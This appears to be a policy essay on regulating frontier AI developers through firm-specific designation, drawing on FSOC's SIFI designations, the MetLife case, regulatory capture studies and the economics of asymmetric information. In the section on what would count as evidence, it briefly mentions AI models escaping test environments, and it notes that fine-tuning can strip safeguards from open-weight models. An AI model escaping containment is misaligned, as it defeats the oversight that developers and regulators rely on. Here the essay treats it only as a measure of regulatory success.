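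Competition authorities get much of their evidence from companies that are losing money because of the conduct they report. Spotify complained to the European Commission about Apple in 2019, and in 2024 the Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion under ordinary competition law. Spotify knew the industry, could document what Apple had done to it and could afford lawyers for five years. Nobody is in a similar position to complain about the risk that an AI model will help cause a pandemic, because the people at risk don't know who they are and the developer's customers may be happy with the product. Rivals might report each other's weak safeguards, but they would hesitate to invite stricter rules for themselves. A safety regulator would therefore depend much more on employees, outside testers and its own inspectors.

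Remedies would need to come earlier. Competition may recover after a dominant firm opens an interface, changes its contracts or sells a business. To prevent a catastrophe, a regulator has to be able to delay a release, restrict who can use a model or order better protection for its weights. The closest existing power is the interim order. Under the DMA, the Commission can make one only if it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to the gatekeeper's users. A safety version would have to protect people who aren't users and be available even when the company has broken no rule, because the rules may not cover the danger.

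Fines can still work if regulators impose them for missed precautions, before any damage occurs. Suppose Ashgrove would gain $300 million by skipping a three-week test, and the regulator catches half of such breaches. The fine has to exceed $600 million to make skipping unprofitable. A ceiling of 10% of turnover allows that for any company with turnover above $6 billion. But the maximum fine would be zero for a well-funded developer with no product or revenue, a problem that rarely arises with dominant firms. A safety law could set the maximum as a share of research spending instead.

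### Financial firms that endanger others

US finance offers a closer precedent. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, and let it designate non-bank financial firms as systemically important financial institutions (SIFIs) based on how much danger they pose to others. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires designated platforms to address risks to society, but the Commission chooses those platforms by their number of users.

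The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) may designate a firm if the firm's financial distress could threaten US financial stability, or if the nature, scale, interconnectedness or mix of its activities could. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), FSOC must consider eleven factors, including the firm's borrowing, its reliance on short-term funding, its ties to other large financial firms, and any other risk-related factor that FSOC considers appropriate. Designation takes a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary. The Federal Reserve then supervises the firm and writes its standards, and FSOC must reconsider the designation at least once a year.

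Neither standard requires market power, but the activities standard is the better model for AI. The distress standard fits AI badly because a financial firm usually harms others by failing, which its owners also want to avoid, whereas an AI developer could endanger the public while remaining profitable.

FSOC has designated four firms under this power, and none of them is still designated.

| Firm | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
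|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can reduce risk. Before FSOC lifted its designation, the company had sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86%. Its parent also had commercial reasons to get out of finance, so designation was not the only cause. Prudential's release is harder to explain, because its total assets grew while it was designated, and FSOC redacted much of the report that justified releasing it.

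### The MetLife case

The insurer MetLife challenged its designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. A federal district court cancelled the designation in 2016 because the council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company.

FSOC's guidance had committed it to assessing how vulnerable a firm was to distress, but with MetLife it assumed the distress and looked only at the consequences. The guidance also required a threat of significant damage to the wider economy. FSOC added up what other firms had at stake if MetLife failed, including $30.6 billion of one kind of security, but never estimated how much they would actually lose. It also declined to deduct $48.7 billion to allow for collateral. The court objected that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". FSOC had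 also not answered MetLife's argument that billions of dollars in new expenses could make the company more likely to fail.

An AI regulator would find it harder than FSOC did to satisfy this court. FSOC had balance sheets and a long history of financial crises to learn from, while nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a particular model will help cause a pandemic. Careful drafting could avoid part of the problem. If the regulator never promised to estimate probabilities, a court could not fault it for breaking that promise. The court also observed that FSOC's concern with MetLife's connections to other firms would have fitted the activities standard, which FSOC hadn't used. If an AI law let the regulator act on specified dangerous abilities or poor security, the regulator would mostly have to prove things it could test.

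The regulator would probably still have to weigh costs unless Congress clearly told it not to. The ruling is well known, but its authority is limited because the first Trump administration dropped the appeal and no higher court decided the question.

### Why SIFI designation stalled

There is no public record of FSOC starting the process for any firm since 2014. Its designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. According to CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), FSOC said it had selected no company for the committee to consider.

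The Congressional Research Service offers several possible explanations. There may be no dangerous non-bank firms left, though the largest have generally grown since 2018. FSOC's members may not believe that designation reduces risk, or designation may have become politically untenable. With only four designated firms, each could say FSOC had singled it out. Three were insurers, so their industry could describe designation as a federal takeover of a business Congress had left to the states.

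The firms were also designated before anyone had settled their duties. The MetLife opinion refers to standards that the Federal Reserve issued for GE Capital in July 2015, so the Congressional Research Service slightly overstates the case when it says that none were finalised for any of the firms. But the three insurers never received theirs, partly because the Federal Reserve struggled to adapt bank rules to a different business. Anyone adapting telecoms or platform rules for AI developers could expect similar trouble.

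FSOC's designations under its other power have lasted much better. In 2012 it designated eight systems that handle payments and settle trades, and all eight are still designated. They took on risk-management duties similar to rules they already followed, and they kept the same main regulators. They also gained access to Federal Reserve accounts and lending. A government could take a similar approach to AI by designating all the leading developers together, building their duties on the safety frameworks they already have and offering something useful in return, such as classified information about attempts to steal their models.

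### The proposed guidance of 2026

FSOC has rewritten its guidance as administrations have changed. In 2019 it made designation a last resort, and in 2023 it removed that restriction. On 25 March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach. Under the proposal, *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), FSOC would first look for risky activities across the financial system and work with existing regulators to address them.

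*Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes the other main changes. FSOC would designate a firm only if the expected benefits justified the costs. It would also have to assess how likely the firm was to fall into distress, and the possible damage to the economy would have to be "severe". After a preliminary review, FSOC would identify steps that the firm or its regulators could take, and would expect them to address material risks within 180 days.

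The proposal doesn't appear to be final yet. The U.S. Treasury (2026) reported after a 15 July meeting that FSOC was still working towards a final version. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), the Treasury's account of the 29 September meeting, lists votes only on the budget and the minutes. The 2023 guidance stays in place until FSOC replaces it.

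Some of FSOC's own members would go further. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC, wants Congress to address what he considers basic flaws in the designation power. He had already warned that an activist council could use it as a weapon against companies, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC's Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025). Travis Hill, who heads the FDIC, said it is extremely difficult to project how one firm's distress would affect the whole system. He concluded that designation inevitably picks winners and losers, and doubted that rules for large banks would work for other kinds of firm.

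Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), written with two other advocacy groups, defends designation as a precaution. It argues that FSOC can easily count the costs to a firm but not the benefit of avoiding a crisis, so a cost-benefit test favours doing nothing. It also points out that Bear Stearns and Silicon Valley Bank seemed healthy just before they failed. FSOC cannot regulate activities itself, so under the new approach it would depend on other agencies choosing to act.

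Hill's doubts about prediction are even more serious for AI, but so is the bias that Public Citizen describes. A company can show what a delayed release cost it, but nobody can show that the delay prevented a pandemic. The activities-first approach also assumes that other regulators exist. Insurers and brokers already have regulators, but no federal agency has comparable authority over AI developers, so Congress would first have to write a uniform law or create a regulator. The 180-day period is also long enough for a developer to replace a model before having to fix the problem.

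### Developers based elsewhere

Most of the leading developers are American, so a UK or EU regulator would mainly be designating foreign companies. Both the UK and the EU already do this with digital platforms. The DMA applies to services offered to users in the EU wherever the gatekeeper is based, and the AI Act covers foreign companies that put a model on the EU market. Under the UK's SMS regime, a significant number of UK users is a sufficient link to the UK. US courts can take a similarly broad view. MetLife argued that it was ineligible for designation, partly because more than 30% of its assets were abroad, and the court disagreed.

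These laws have force mainly because companies want access to the market. That works for competition policy, because a firm that leaves a country can no longer exploit customers there, but it works much less well for catastrophic risk. If Ashgrove rejects the UK's terms and blocks British users, someone elsewhere can still use its model to make a pathogen that infects people in Britain. If Ashgrove uses the model only internally in California, it has no British sales to lose.

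A regulator has more control over staff, offices and computers in its own country than over those abroad. The UK could inspect Google DeepMind's work in London, for example, and the United States could inspect the work of most frontier developers. A smaller country might therefore achieve more by sharing evidence and tests with US regulators than by writing its own duties for American companies.

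Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are an even bigger problem for a regime that regulates specific firms. The regulator can require a designated developer to test a model before publishing it, including for how easily someone could remove its safeguards with further training. After publication, any of thousands of people unknown to the regulator might be responsible for the most dangerous version. If the original developer is in China, as DeepSeek is, a British or American regulator may be unable to require these tests.

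A regulator could designate the websites that distribute model weights and the cloud companies that run large models. There are fewer of them, and some are within its jurisdiction. This would resemble telecoms regulation, which often concentrates on the part of a network that everyone has to use. But people can share files directly and run small models on their own computers, so designation would slow the spread of a dangerous model but not stop it.

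### Companies that withhold products

Companies can also respond to designation by keeping a product out of a market. On 8 June 2026, Apple said it would not include Siri AI in that year's iPhone and iPad software in the EU (Apple, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). It gave no date for a later launch (Stan, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026). Apple still planned to offer the assistant to EU users on Macs and its Vision headset, whose operating systems the Commission has not designated.

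The DMA requires Apple to give rival assistants equal access to the iPhone. Apple said that the Commission's reading would force it to give any assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan to introduce a solution over 18 months. Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, reports the Commission's reply that nothing in the DMA prevented Apple from launching Siri AI in the EU and that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, reports that in October Bloomberg's Mark Gurman expected the delay to last at least another five months and saw it as an attempt to pressure the Commission. The DMA can't explain every delay, though, because Apple is also withholding the assistant from China, according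 to Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of Apple's European delay is due to the law and how much is bargaining. Either way, Apple was prepared to disappoint customers in a market of about 450 million people. A frontier developer could also delay a model in response to safety rules, and a smaller country would have less bargaining power. Its people would lose the model's benefits, including help with finding flaws in their own software, but would still face most of the risk. A safety regulator may itself want a company to hold a model back until it passes a test, but for catastrophic risks, that does much good only if the company holds it back everywhere.

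### What would count as evidence

A long period without an AI catastrophe would be very weak evidence that designation had worked. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without designation and 0.5% with it. The chance of ten safe years is then about 90% without designation and 95% with it.

Regulators would learn more from frequent events. If firm-specific duties work, outside testers should find a developer's safeguards harder to defeat once the developer has a duty to improve them, and those safeguards should improve more than those of similar companies without the duty. Inspectors should find some serious flaws that the company's own tests missed, early enough for the company to fix them before release. Escapes from test environments should also become rarer, although better reporting might increase the number recorded at first.

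The regulator also needs to test whether it is designating the right companies. It could record in advance how dangerous it thinks each developer is, including smaller ones like Birchfield that it decides not to designate, and compare those judgements with later test results and incidents. If the worst problems kept appearing at companies it had not designated, the trigger for designation would be wrong, however well the duties worked.

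Another useful test is whether developers apply a required change worldwide. They almost certainly would if they had to protect a model's weights, because the same weights serve customers in many countries. A duty about what a chatbot may tell people in Britain would be much easier to confine to Britain.

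## Capture by firms and pressure from governments

A safety regulator with firm-specific powers would deal with the same few frontier developers for years, and each developer would have a strong interest in how its own duties were worded. Over time the companies might win the regulator over, which economists call regulatory capture. A government might also use the regulator's powers to reward companies that support it and punish those that criticize it. Uniform laws carry both risks too, so the important question is how much firm-specific duties would increase them.

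### How firms gain influence

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually obtains regulation for its own benefit. For example, when railways were losing business to trucks in the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler thought industries with enough political power would above all seek to keep out new rivals. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had not allowed any new trunk airlines by the time he wrote.

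Designation is less useful than a licence for keeping out rivals, because companies the regulator hasn't designated can enter the market freely. Ashgrove, the hypothetical large developer, might still press the regulator to designate Birchfield, its much smaller competitor. But Moss and Carpenter write in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that firms today probably try to weaken rules more often than they try to exploit them. They call efforts to weaken rules corrosive capture.

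*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models capture in a setting with Congress, an agency and a firm. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency sometimes finds out, and can then tell Congress or pretend that it learned nothing, but it can't invent evidence. If Congress doesn't know that costs are low, it has to offer terms that a high-cost firm could accept. A low-cost firm keeps the difference as extra profit, so it will pay the agency not to tell Congress.

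Secret favours are wasteful, because both sides risk punishment and a disguised benefit is worth less than cash. In the model, it costs the firm 1 + λ dollars to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit, so a firm with an amount Δ at stake can offer benefits worth at most Δ/(1 + λ). Suppose Ashgrove would gain $300 million if officials kept quiet about a bad test result, and λ is 2. It could offer the officials favours worth up to $100 million to them. The government could try to offer a larger reward for honesty, but no civil service pays such sums. Laffont and Tirole (1991), the published version of the paper, concludes that governments respond to this danger by reducing what interest groups have at stake in regulation.

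Firm-specific duties tend to give a firm more to gain from influencing its regulator. If the regulator relaxes a rule for everyone, Ashgrove and its rivals all save money. If it relaxes only Ashgrove's duty, Ashgrove saves money and also gains an advantage over its rivals.

The model also suggests that groups have more power when they benefit from Congress being uninformed. A developer that wants to hide a danger only needs the agency to stay silent, while campaigners who want it exposed need the agency to find evidence. But Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress itself serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification.

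Cash bribes are possible but uncommon. Laffont and Tirole think officials are more often influenced by hopes of a later job, friendships with people in the industry, and a wish to avoid public criticism. Firms can also give money to politicians who have power over the agency. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews further models in which firms influence officials through the information they supply or through threats. Officials can also adopt an industry's worldview without expecting anything in return, which Moss and Carpenter, drawing on work by James Kwak, call cultural capture.

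Repeated bargaining with a few firms could strengthen or weaken each of these routes.

| Route | How it could become stronger | How it could become weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | A firm keeps the whole benefit of a concession in its own duties | Rivals have the knowledge and the motive to object |
| Shared staff | Officials who work on one developer for years adopt its assumptions | Former engineers know where a company might hide problems |
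| Reliance on a firm's expertise | Officials need the firm's cooperation again next year | Officials can check new claims against what the firm told them before |
| Hope of later jobs | Officials see which firms hire helpful regulators | Outsiders can easily track moves to a handful of employers |
| Threats to sue or leave | A firm can repeat a threat that worked | Officials learn which threats are empty |

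A firm can influence regulators without an explicit deal by repeatedly hiring officials who have favored it. De Chiara and Schwarz, in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, find that a firm may prefer offering jobs to paying bribes because everyone can see the jobs. When one friendly official gets a well-paid job, the others learn that the firm rewards favorable treatment. No one has to promise anything, so a law against corrupt agreements is hard to apply.

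*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) traced the careers of senior US federal regulators and found that those who moved back and forth between government and business enforced the rules more strictly. A tough record may show future employers that an official understands the rules, or stricter agencies may attract people with business experience. A waiting period before officials can join a developer they supervised therefore seems sensible, but a ban on hiring from developers would keep out many of the people best able to test a model.

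### Evidence from telecoms and banking

In 2006 Dal Bó called the evidence on the causes and effects of capture "scarce". Moss and Carpenter quote this judgement and think it is still broadly right, though less so than before. They also warn against inferring capture from the fact that an industry likes a decision. In 1927 US regulators refused to open more radio frequencies to broadcasting, and historians have often blamed existing broadcasters' influence. But listeners and radio manufacturers supported the decision too, and a study in Moss and Carpenter's book found essentially no evidence of capture.

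Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where it doesn't. Suppose a safety rule brings $10 billion a year in benefits and costs $4 billion. If industry influence removes $3 billion of the benefit, the rule is still worth having. They suspect that strong capture is rare, so the best response is usually to improve a regulator rather than abolish it.

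Three studies of telecoms and banking measure influence on regulators' decisions. None compares firm-specific duties with uniform ones, so they offer only partial evidence on whether firm-specific duties make regulators easier to influence.

de Figueiredo and Edwards (2005), in *Does Private Money Buy Public Policy?*, studied the prices that US states let dominant telephone companies charge rivals for using their lines. These prices were supposed to reflect costs, but at the end of 2002 a line in central Houston cost $12.14 a month and one in Manhattan only $7.70. The study covered 48 states over three electoral cycles between 1997 and 2002, with 133 observations. It compared each price with the share of telecoms companies' campaign contributions to state legislators that came from the rivals.

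When the rivals' share rose by 10 percentage points, the price fell by about 4% of its average. De Figueiredo and Edwards allowed for lasting differences between states, national trends and the possibility that prices affected contributions. Their simplest regression showed no effect, so the result depends on these adjustments. They calculate that, to account for the whole effect, the factors they left out would have to explain more than five times as much of the variation in contributions as the factors they included.

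This is the closest evidence on firm-specific rules, because each price applied to one dominant company's network. It suggests that firms can influence a regulator by giving money to the politicians who oversee it, even if they offer the regulator nothing. But companies with opposing interests funded both sides of the argument in telecoms, and in AI no comparable industry represents the people who might die in a pandemic.

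Governments can also have interests of their own. *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) examines 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003, when many governments still owned shares in the former telephone monopoly. It uses 101 observations of the per-minute fee that new companies paid to connect calls to the former monopoly's network. It scores regulators' independence on 12 features, including fixed terms, sources of funding and the legislature's role in appointments.

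A fully state-owned operator could charge about 0.38 euro cents a minute more than a fully private one when the regulator had an average level of independence. Each additional feature of independence reduced that advantage by about 0.34 cents. Simpler estimates put the advantage at 0.46 cents and the reduction at 0.20. Across both sets of estimates, it would take between one and three extra features to remove the advantage. The regulator's independence made no detectable difference when the operator was private.

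These estimates are less certain than they look, because something else about a country might affect both its fees and its regulator's independence. Edwards and Waverman tried to correct for this with a substitute measure that sorted the original independence scores into three groups. Because it came from the same scores, it probably removed only part of the problem. *Regulation and state ownership*, a separate study of EU telecoms from 2000 to 2004, found only weak evidence that state-owned firms got better terms. Still, the mechanism is plausible for AI, because a government that wants a developer to supply its armed forces or build data centres has reasons to ask the regulator for leniency, even if it owns no shares.

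Banking offers the best evidence on officials' judgement. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same US banks between 1996 and 2010, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The examiners took turns inspecting each bank, usually every 12 or 18 months. Because the law fixed the order in advance, differences between their ratings are unlikely to reflect changes in the bank's health.

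Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's ratings over time. The gap between state and federal ratings was largest for management quality, where examiners had the most discretion. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures.

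Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues said in a 2012 version of their paper that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states. By 2013 they found no support for corruption, including the hope of later jobs, as the reason for the states' leniency. State examiners had fewer resources and seemed to worry more about the local economy, especially unemployment.

The study shows that discretion over individual firms can produce quite different results depending on who exercises it. It doesn't show that firm-specific rules cause leniency, because the rules were identical for both groups of examiners. Most of the banks were also small. The comparison with AI is clearest where developers are important employers. California's officials might be lenient with Ashgrove because they fear for jobs in San Francisco, even if none of them wants to work for the company.

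### The CMA's new chair

On 21 January 2025, the UK government announced that Marcus Bokkerink would step down as chair of the CMA and that Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, would replace him temporarily. The SMS regime had taken effect three weeks earlier, and the CMA had opened its first investigation under it, into Google's search services, a week before the announcement.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said the government wanted regulators to make pro-business decisions that would help the economy grow. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, suggested that Bokkerink had made way for someone who shared the government's aims. Critics objected that ministers had put a former executive of a large technology company in charge of a regulator that was about to decide which such companies to designate. They also saw the change as a warning to the CMA's staff.

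The CMA carried on with the new regime. Two days after the announcement, it opened investigations into Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. In October 2025 it designated Google in search and both companies in mobile platforms, and on 16 October 2026 it published its proposed decision to designate Microsoft. It also promised faster, more predictable and more proportionate decisions. In February 2026 it turned to commitments from Apple and Google on some app store problems instead of immediately imposing conduct requirements.

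These designations are evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that the new chair would stop the regime from working. Leniency in the duties would be harder to detect, because nobody knows what the CMA would have required under Bokkerink. A regulator can sensibly accept commitments to get quick results, but it can also accept them to avoid a dispute with the firm. Gurr's career may matter less than ministers' decision to change the chair because they wanted different priorities, since the next chair will know that ministers can do so again.

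This case also doesn't fit Laffont and Tirole's model, in which elected politicians try to stop an agency from favouring industry. Here the politicians asked for a friendlier approach to business.

### Influence over AI policy

Early evidence on AI comes mainly from interviews. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking how companies try to influence that policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information. Seven described officials deferring to companies because of the companies' status, and seven described influence through the media.

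The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that emphasised the wrong goals. This resembles corrosive capture more than the barriers to entry that Stigler described. The 17 interviews can show which methods of capture informed people have noticed, but not how often those methods succeed.

Since then, companies and investors have started to spend far more on elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose what it considers excessive AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. De Figueiredo and Edwards found that influence in telecoms depended on each side's share of the money. If the same is true of AI, Anthropic's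 donation may offset some of its opponents' influence, but it also lets one developer help decide which safeguards the public gets.

People already move between government and AI developers in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up its British counterpart as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year, on condition that he didn't lobby the UK government for two years after leaving office. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These moves show that the field is small and that it would be hard to staff a regulator with people who have never worked for a developer and never will. They are not evidence that anyone did a company a favour.

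### When governments single out companies

Stigler also mentioned the opposite danger, that the state might single out an industry "to be used for alien purposes". A power to regulate named firms makes this easier, because an official can hurt one company without having to defend a rule that also hurts its competitors.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant mainly for suppliers that might let foreign adversaries sabotage US systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

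The government argued that a private supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use its products. A government can reasonably choose a different supplier for that reason, but the supply-chain label went further because it threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, partly because the Pentagon's records cited the company's statements to the press. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

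The Pentagon dispute shows that a government can use a designation meant for one purpose against a company it is arguing with about something else. It isn't a test of safety regulation, because the Pentagon used procurement powers.

The informal review of new models raises a different problem, because it has no published criteria. The administration may have had good safety reasons when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, since models that are very good at hacking call for caution. But outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were treating the two companies alike, and neither company could be sure what would satisfy them.

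By August, ARI was claiming that the administration regularly prevented releases in this way. ARI campaigns for a federal law that would replace the informal system, so it has a reason to stress the system's faults. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the government was close to completing a voluntary review process. It was still unclear how reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether companies could really refuse.

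A formal designation regime could improve on this by making officials follow a known procedure, but it could also give them a new way to threaten companies. If a regulator can revise Ashgrove's duties, a minister who dislikes something Ashgrove has said can hint that a revision is coming. Ashgrove may give in before the regulator acts, so there is no decision to publish or appeal. Ministers can also use lighter duties as a favour, for example to reward a company that agrees to build a data centre in a politically useful place. Uniform duties offer some protection because ministers can't change them for one company, though they might still influence which companies are inspected.

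Foreign governments may apply pressure too. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. A neutral threshold written into law might be easier to defend in a trade dispute than a British list of mostly American developers, although the DMA's thresholds haven't protected it from this complaint.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

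Publishing reasons helps against both capture and government pressure. MetLife could show that regulators had departed from their own guidance because they had published it, and Anthropic could use the Pentagon's records in court. With AI, however, some reasons would explain how to misuse a model. A regulator could publish its criteria and its conclusion but give the dangerous details only to judges and a few legislators with security clearance. If it can hide most of its reasoning, as US regulators did when they released the insurer Prudential from supervision, the public can't judge whether the decision was sound.

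Appeals protect companies from governments better than they protect the public from capture, because a developer will sue over a duty it considers too strict but has no reason to sue over one that is too weak. Officials who expect lawsuits only from developers may become cautious in their favour. The MetLife and Anthropic cases show that US courts are willing to check decisions about individual firms, at least for a while, but they provide little evidence about whether the prospect of an appeal makes regulators more lenient.

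Fixed terms are meant to let regulators make unpopular decisions without losing their jobs. Edwards and Waverman's results support independence as a whole, but they can't show how much of the benefit comes from fixed terms. The results held when the researchers removed any one of the 12 features from their score. Formal rules may also matter less than political habits. The UK scored only 5.75 out of 12 even though most experts regarded its telecoms regulator as the most independent in the EU. A fixed term gives little protection if ministers can persuade a regulator to resign or a president can ignore the term. Bokkerink left the CMA well before the end of his five-year term, and US presidents can now dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies at will.

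Edwards and Waverman counted industry fees as a sign of a regulator's independence from government, but fees can also make a regulator depend on the companies it supervises, a familiar worry about FINRA. With only six developers paying, losing one developer's fees would noticeably reduce the budget. A compulsory levy set by law for several years would make the regulator less dependent on both government and developers, because neither a minister nor a developer could cut its budget after an unwelcome decision. There is little direct evidence that this works, since the telecoms study couldn't separate the effect of funding from the effects of the other features.

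Giving third parties the right to challenge a regulator's decisions addresses the imbalance in appeals. Under the UK's 2024 Act, anyone with a sufficient interest can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review many of the CMA's decisions in the SMS regime, so rivals can challenge decisions they think are too lenient as well as those they think are too strict. A safety law could give similar rights to public health bodies, security researchers and representatives of developers' staff.

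It matters who gets these rights. De Figueiredo and Edwards tested whether telephone prices differed in states that gave consumer advocates a formal role. The wholesale price of city-centre lines appeared to be higher there, though the result narrowly missed even a weak threshold for statistical significance. They suspect that the advocates protected households, whose bills businesses subsidised, at the expense of business customers. An AI regulator that gave a formal role only to businesses that use the models might similarly hear much more about delays than about the risk of pandemics.

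A second examiner could help where no outside group exists to complain. ARI proposes that, once there are enough accredited private examiners, each developer would choose one for each area of risk and the government would assign another. Federal officials would always conduct some examinations themselves. If the examiners that developers chose kept giving better marks than the others, the regulator would have evidence of leniency like that in the banking study.

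State and federal examiners both inspected US banks in each period until they began taking turns, and Agarwal and colleagues found that oversight became more lenient after the change. It would therefore be safer for Ashgrove to have both examiners test each major model than to have them alternate.

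## What the regulator can find out

A regulator free from industry capture and political pressure can still write bad duties if it doesn't know enough about the firms it regulates. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mainly for monopolies such as telephone companies, whose regulators had to set prices without knowing what the service cost to provide. Their work helps show when separate duties for each firm are worthwhile.

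### Hidden information and hidden action

Hidden information is a relevant fact that the firm knows and the regulator doesn't. Ashgrove, the invented large developer, may know that its new model gives unusually good advice on making a pathogen. Hidden action is something the firm does, or fails to do, that the regulator can't see. Ashgrove could report truthfully that its tests found no danger, even though its staff had spent only an afternoon looking.

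A regulator can get at hidden information by giving the firm a reason to tell the truth, and it can influence hidden action by rewarding or penalising a result it can observe. The second method is hard to apply to catastrophic risk, because careless developers, like careful ones, will usually not cause a catastrophe, so the regulator sees the same result from both.

AI regulators also lack expertise. Singer and colleagues note that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, so officials may not understand documents they obtain.

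### Menus, price caps and audits

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) works out what a regulator should do when only the firm knows its costs. Suppose a telephone line costs a company either £5 or £8 a month to supply, and the regulator covers whatever cost the company reports. A company whose cost is £5 gains £3 a line each month by reporting £8. If the regulator would let a company that reports £8 supply a million lines, the false report is worth £3 million a month, and the company will report £5 only if that earns it at least as much profit.

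The regulator can reduce the gain from lying by letting a company that reports a cost of £8 supply only 800,000 lines, at a higher price. A low-cost company would then gain £2.4 million by lying. Baron and Myerson found that the best policy generally includes some deliberate undersupply of this kind. The low-cost company supplies the efficient amount and keeps some extra profit, which economists call an information rent, while the high-cost company supplies less than the efficient amount.

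Laffont and Tirole (1993) added hidden action in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation*. In their model, the regulator can read the firm's accounts but can't tell whether its costs are high because the work is hard or because its managers are lazy. The regulator therefore offers a menu of contracts. One pays a fixed sum and lets the firm keep whatever it saves, while another reimburses most of the firm's costs but leaves it little profit. An efficient firm chooses the fixed sum, which reveals that it is efficient.

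In 1995, the US Federal Communications Commission offered large local telephone companies a similar choice. They could cut certain prices by 4% a year relative to inflation and share high profits with customers, or cut them by 5.3% and keep all the profit. An AI regulator could let developers choose between a 60-day wait before each release and a 10-day wait with inspectors working inside the company all year. A developer with good safety practices should mind the inspectors less.

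A price cap is simpler because every firm gets the same terms. When the UK privatised British Telecom (BT) in 1984, it required the company to hold the average increase in its main prices at least three percentage points below inflation for five years. BT could keep any savings beyond those needed to meet the cap. In AI safety, the nearest equivalent is a target for results. For example, a regulator could require a model's safeguards to withstand skilled testers for at least 20 hours, and let the developer choose the method.

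Regulators can also check what a firm tells them. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) concludes that a regulator should concentrate its audits on firms that report high costs, because those firms have something to gain from lying. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator would focus its audits on developers that say a safeguard is impractical.

### The ratchet effect

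A firm that reveals how well it can do may get a harder target next time. Economists call this the ratchet effect and first described it among Soviet factory managers, who held back output so that planners wouldn't raise their quotas.

BT's price cap tightened from three percentage points below inflation in 1984 to 4.5 in 1989, 6.25 in 1991 and 7.5 in 1993. In 1997 the Federal Communications Commission replaced the menu of targets companies had chosen from with a single target of 6.5%, tougher than any on the menu. Neither case proves that companies held back efficiency gains, because better technology was cutting everyone's costs. But other companies could see that regulators set tougher targets for firms that became more efficient.

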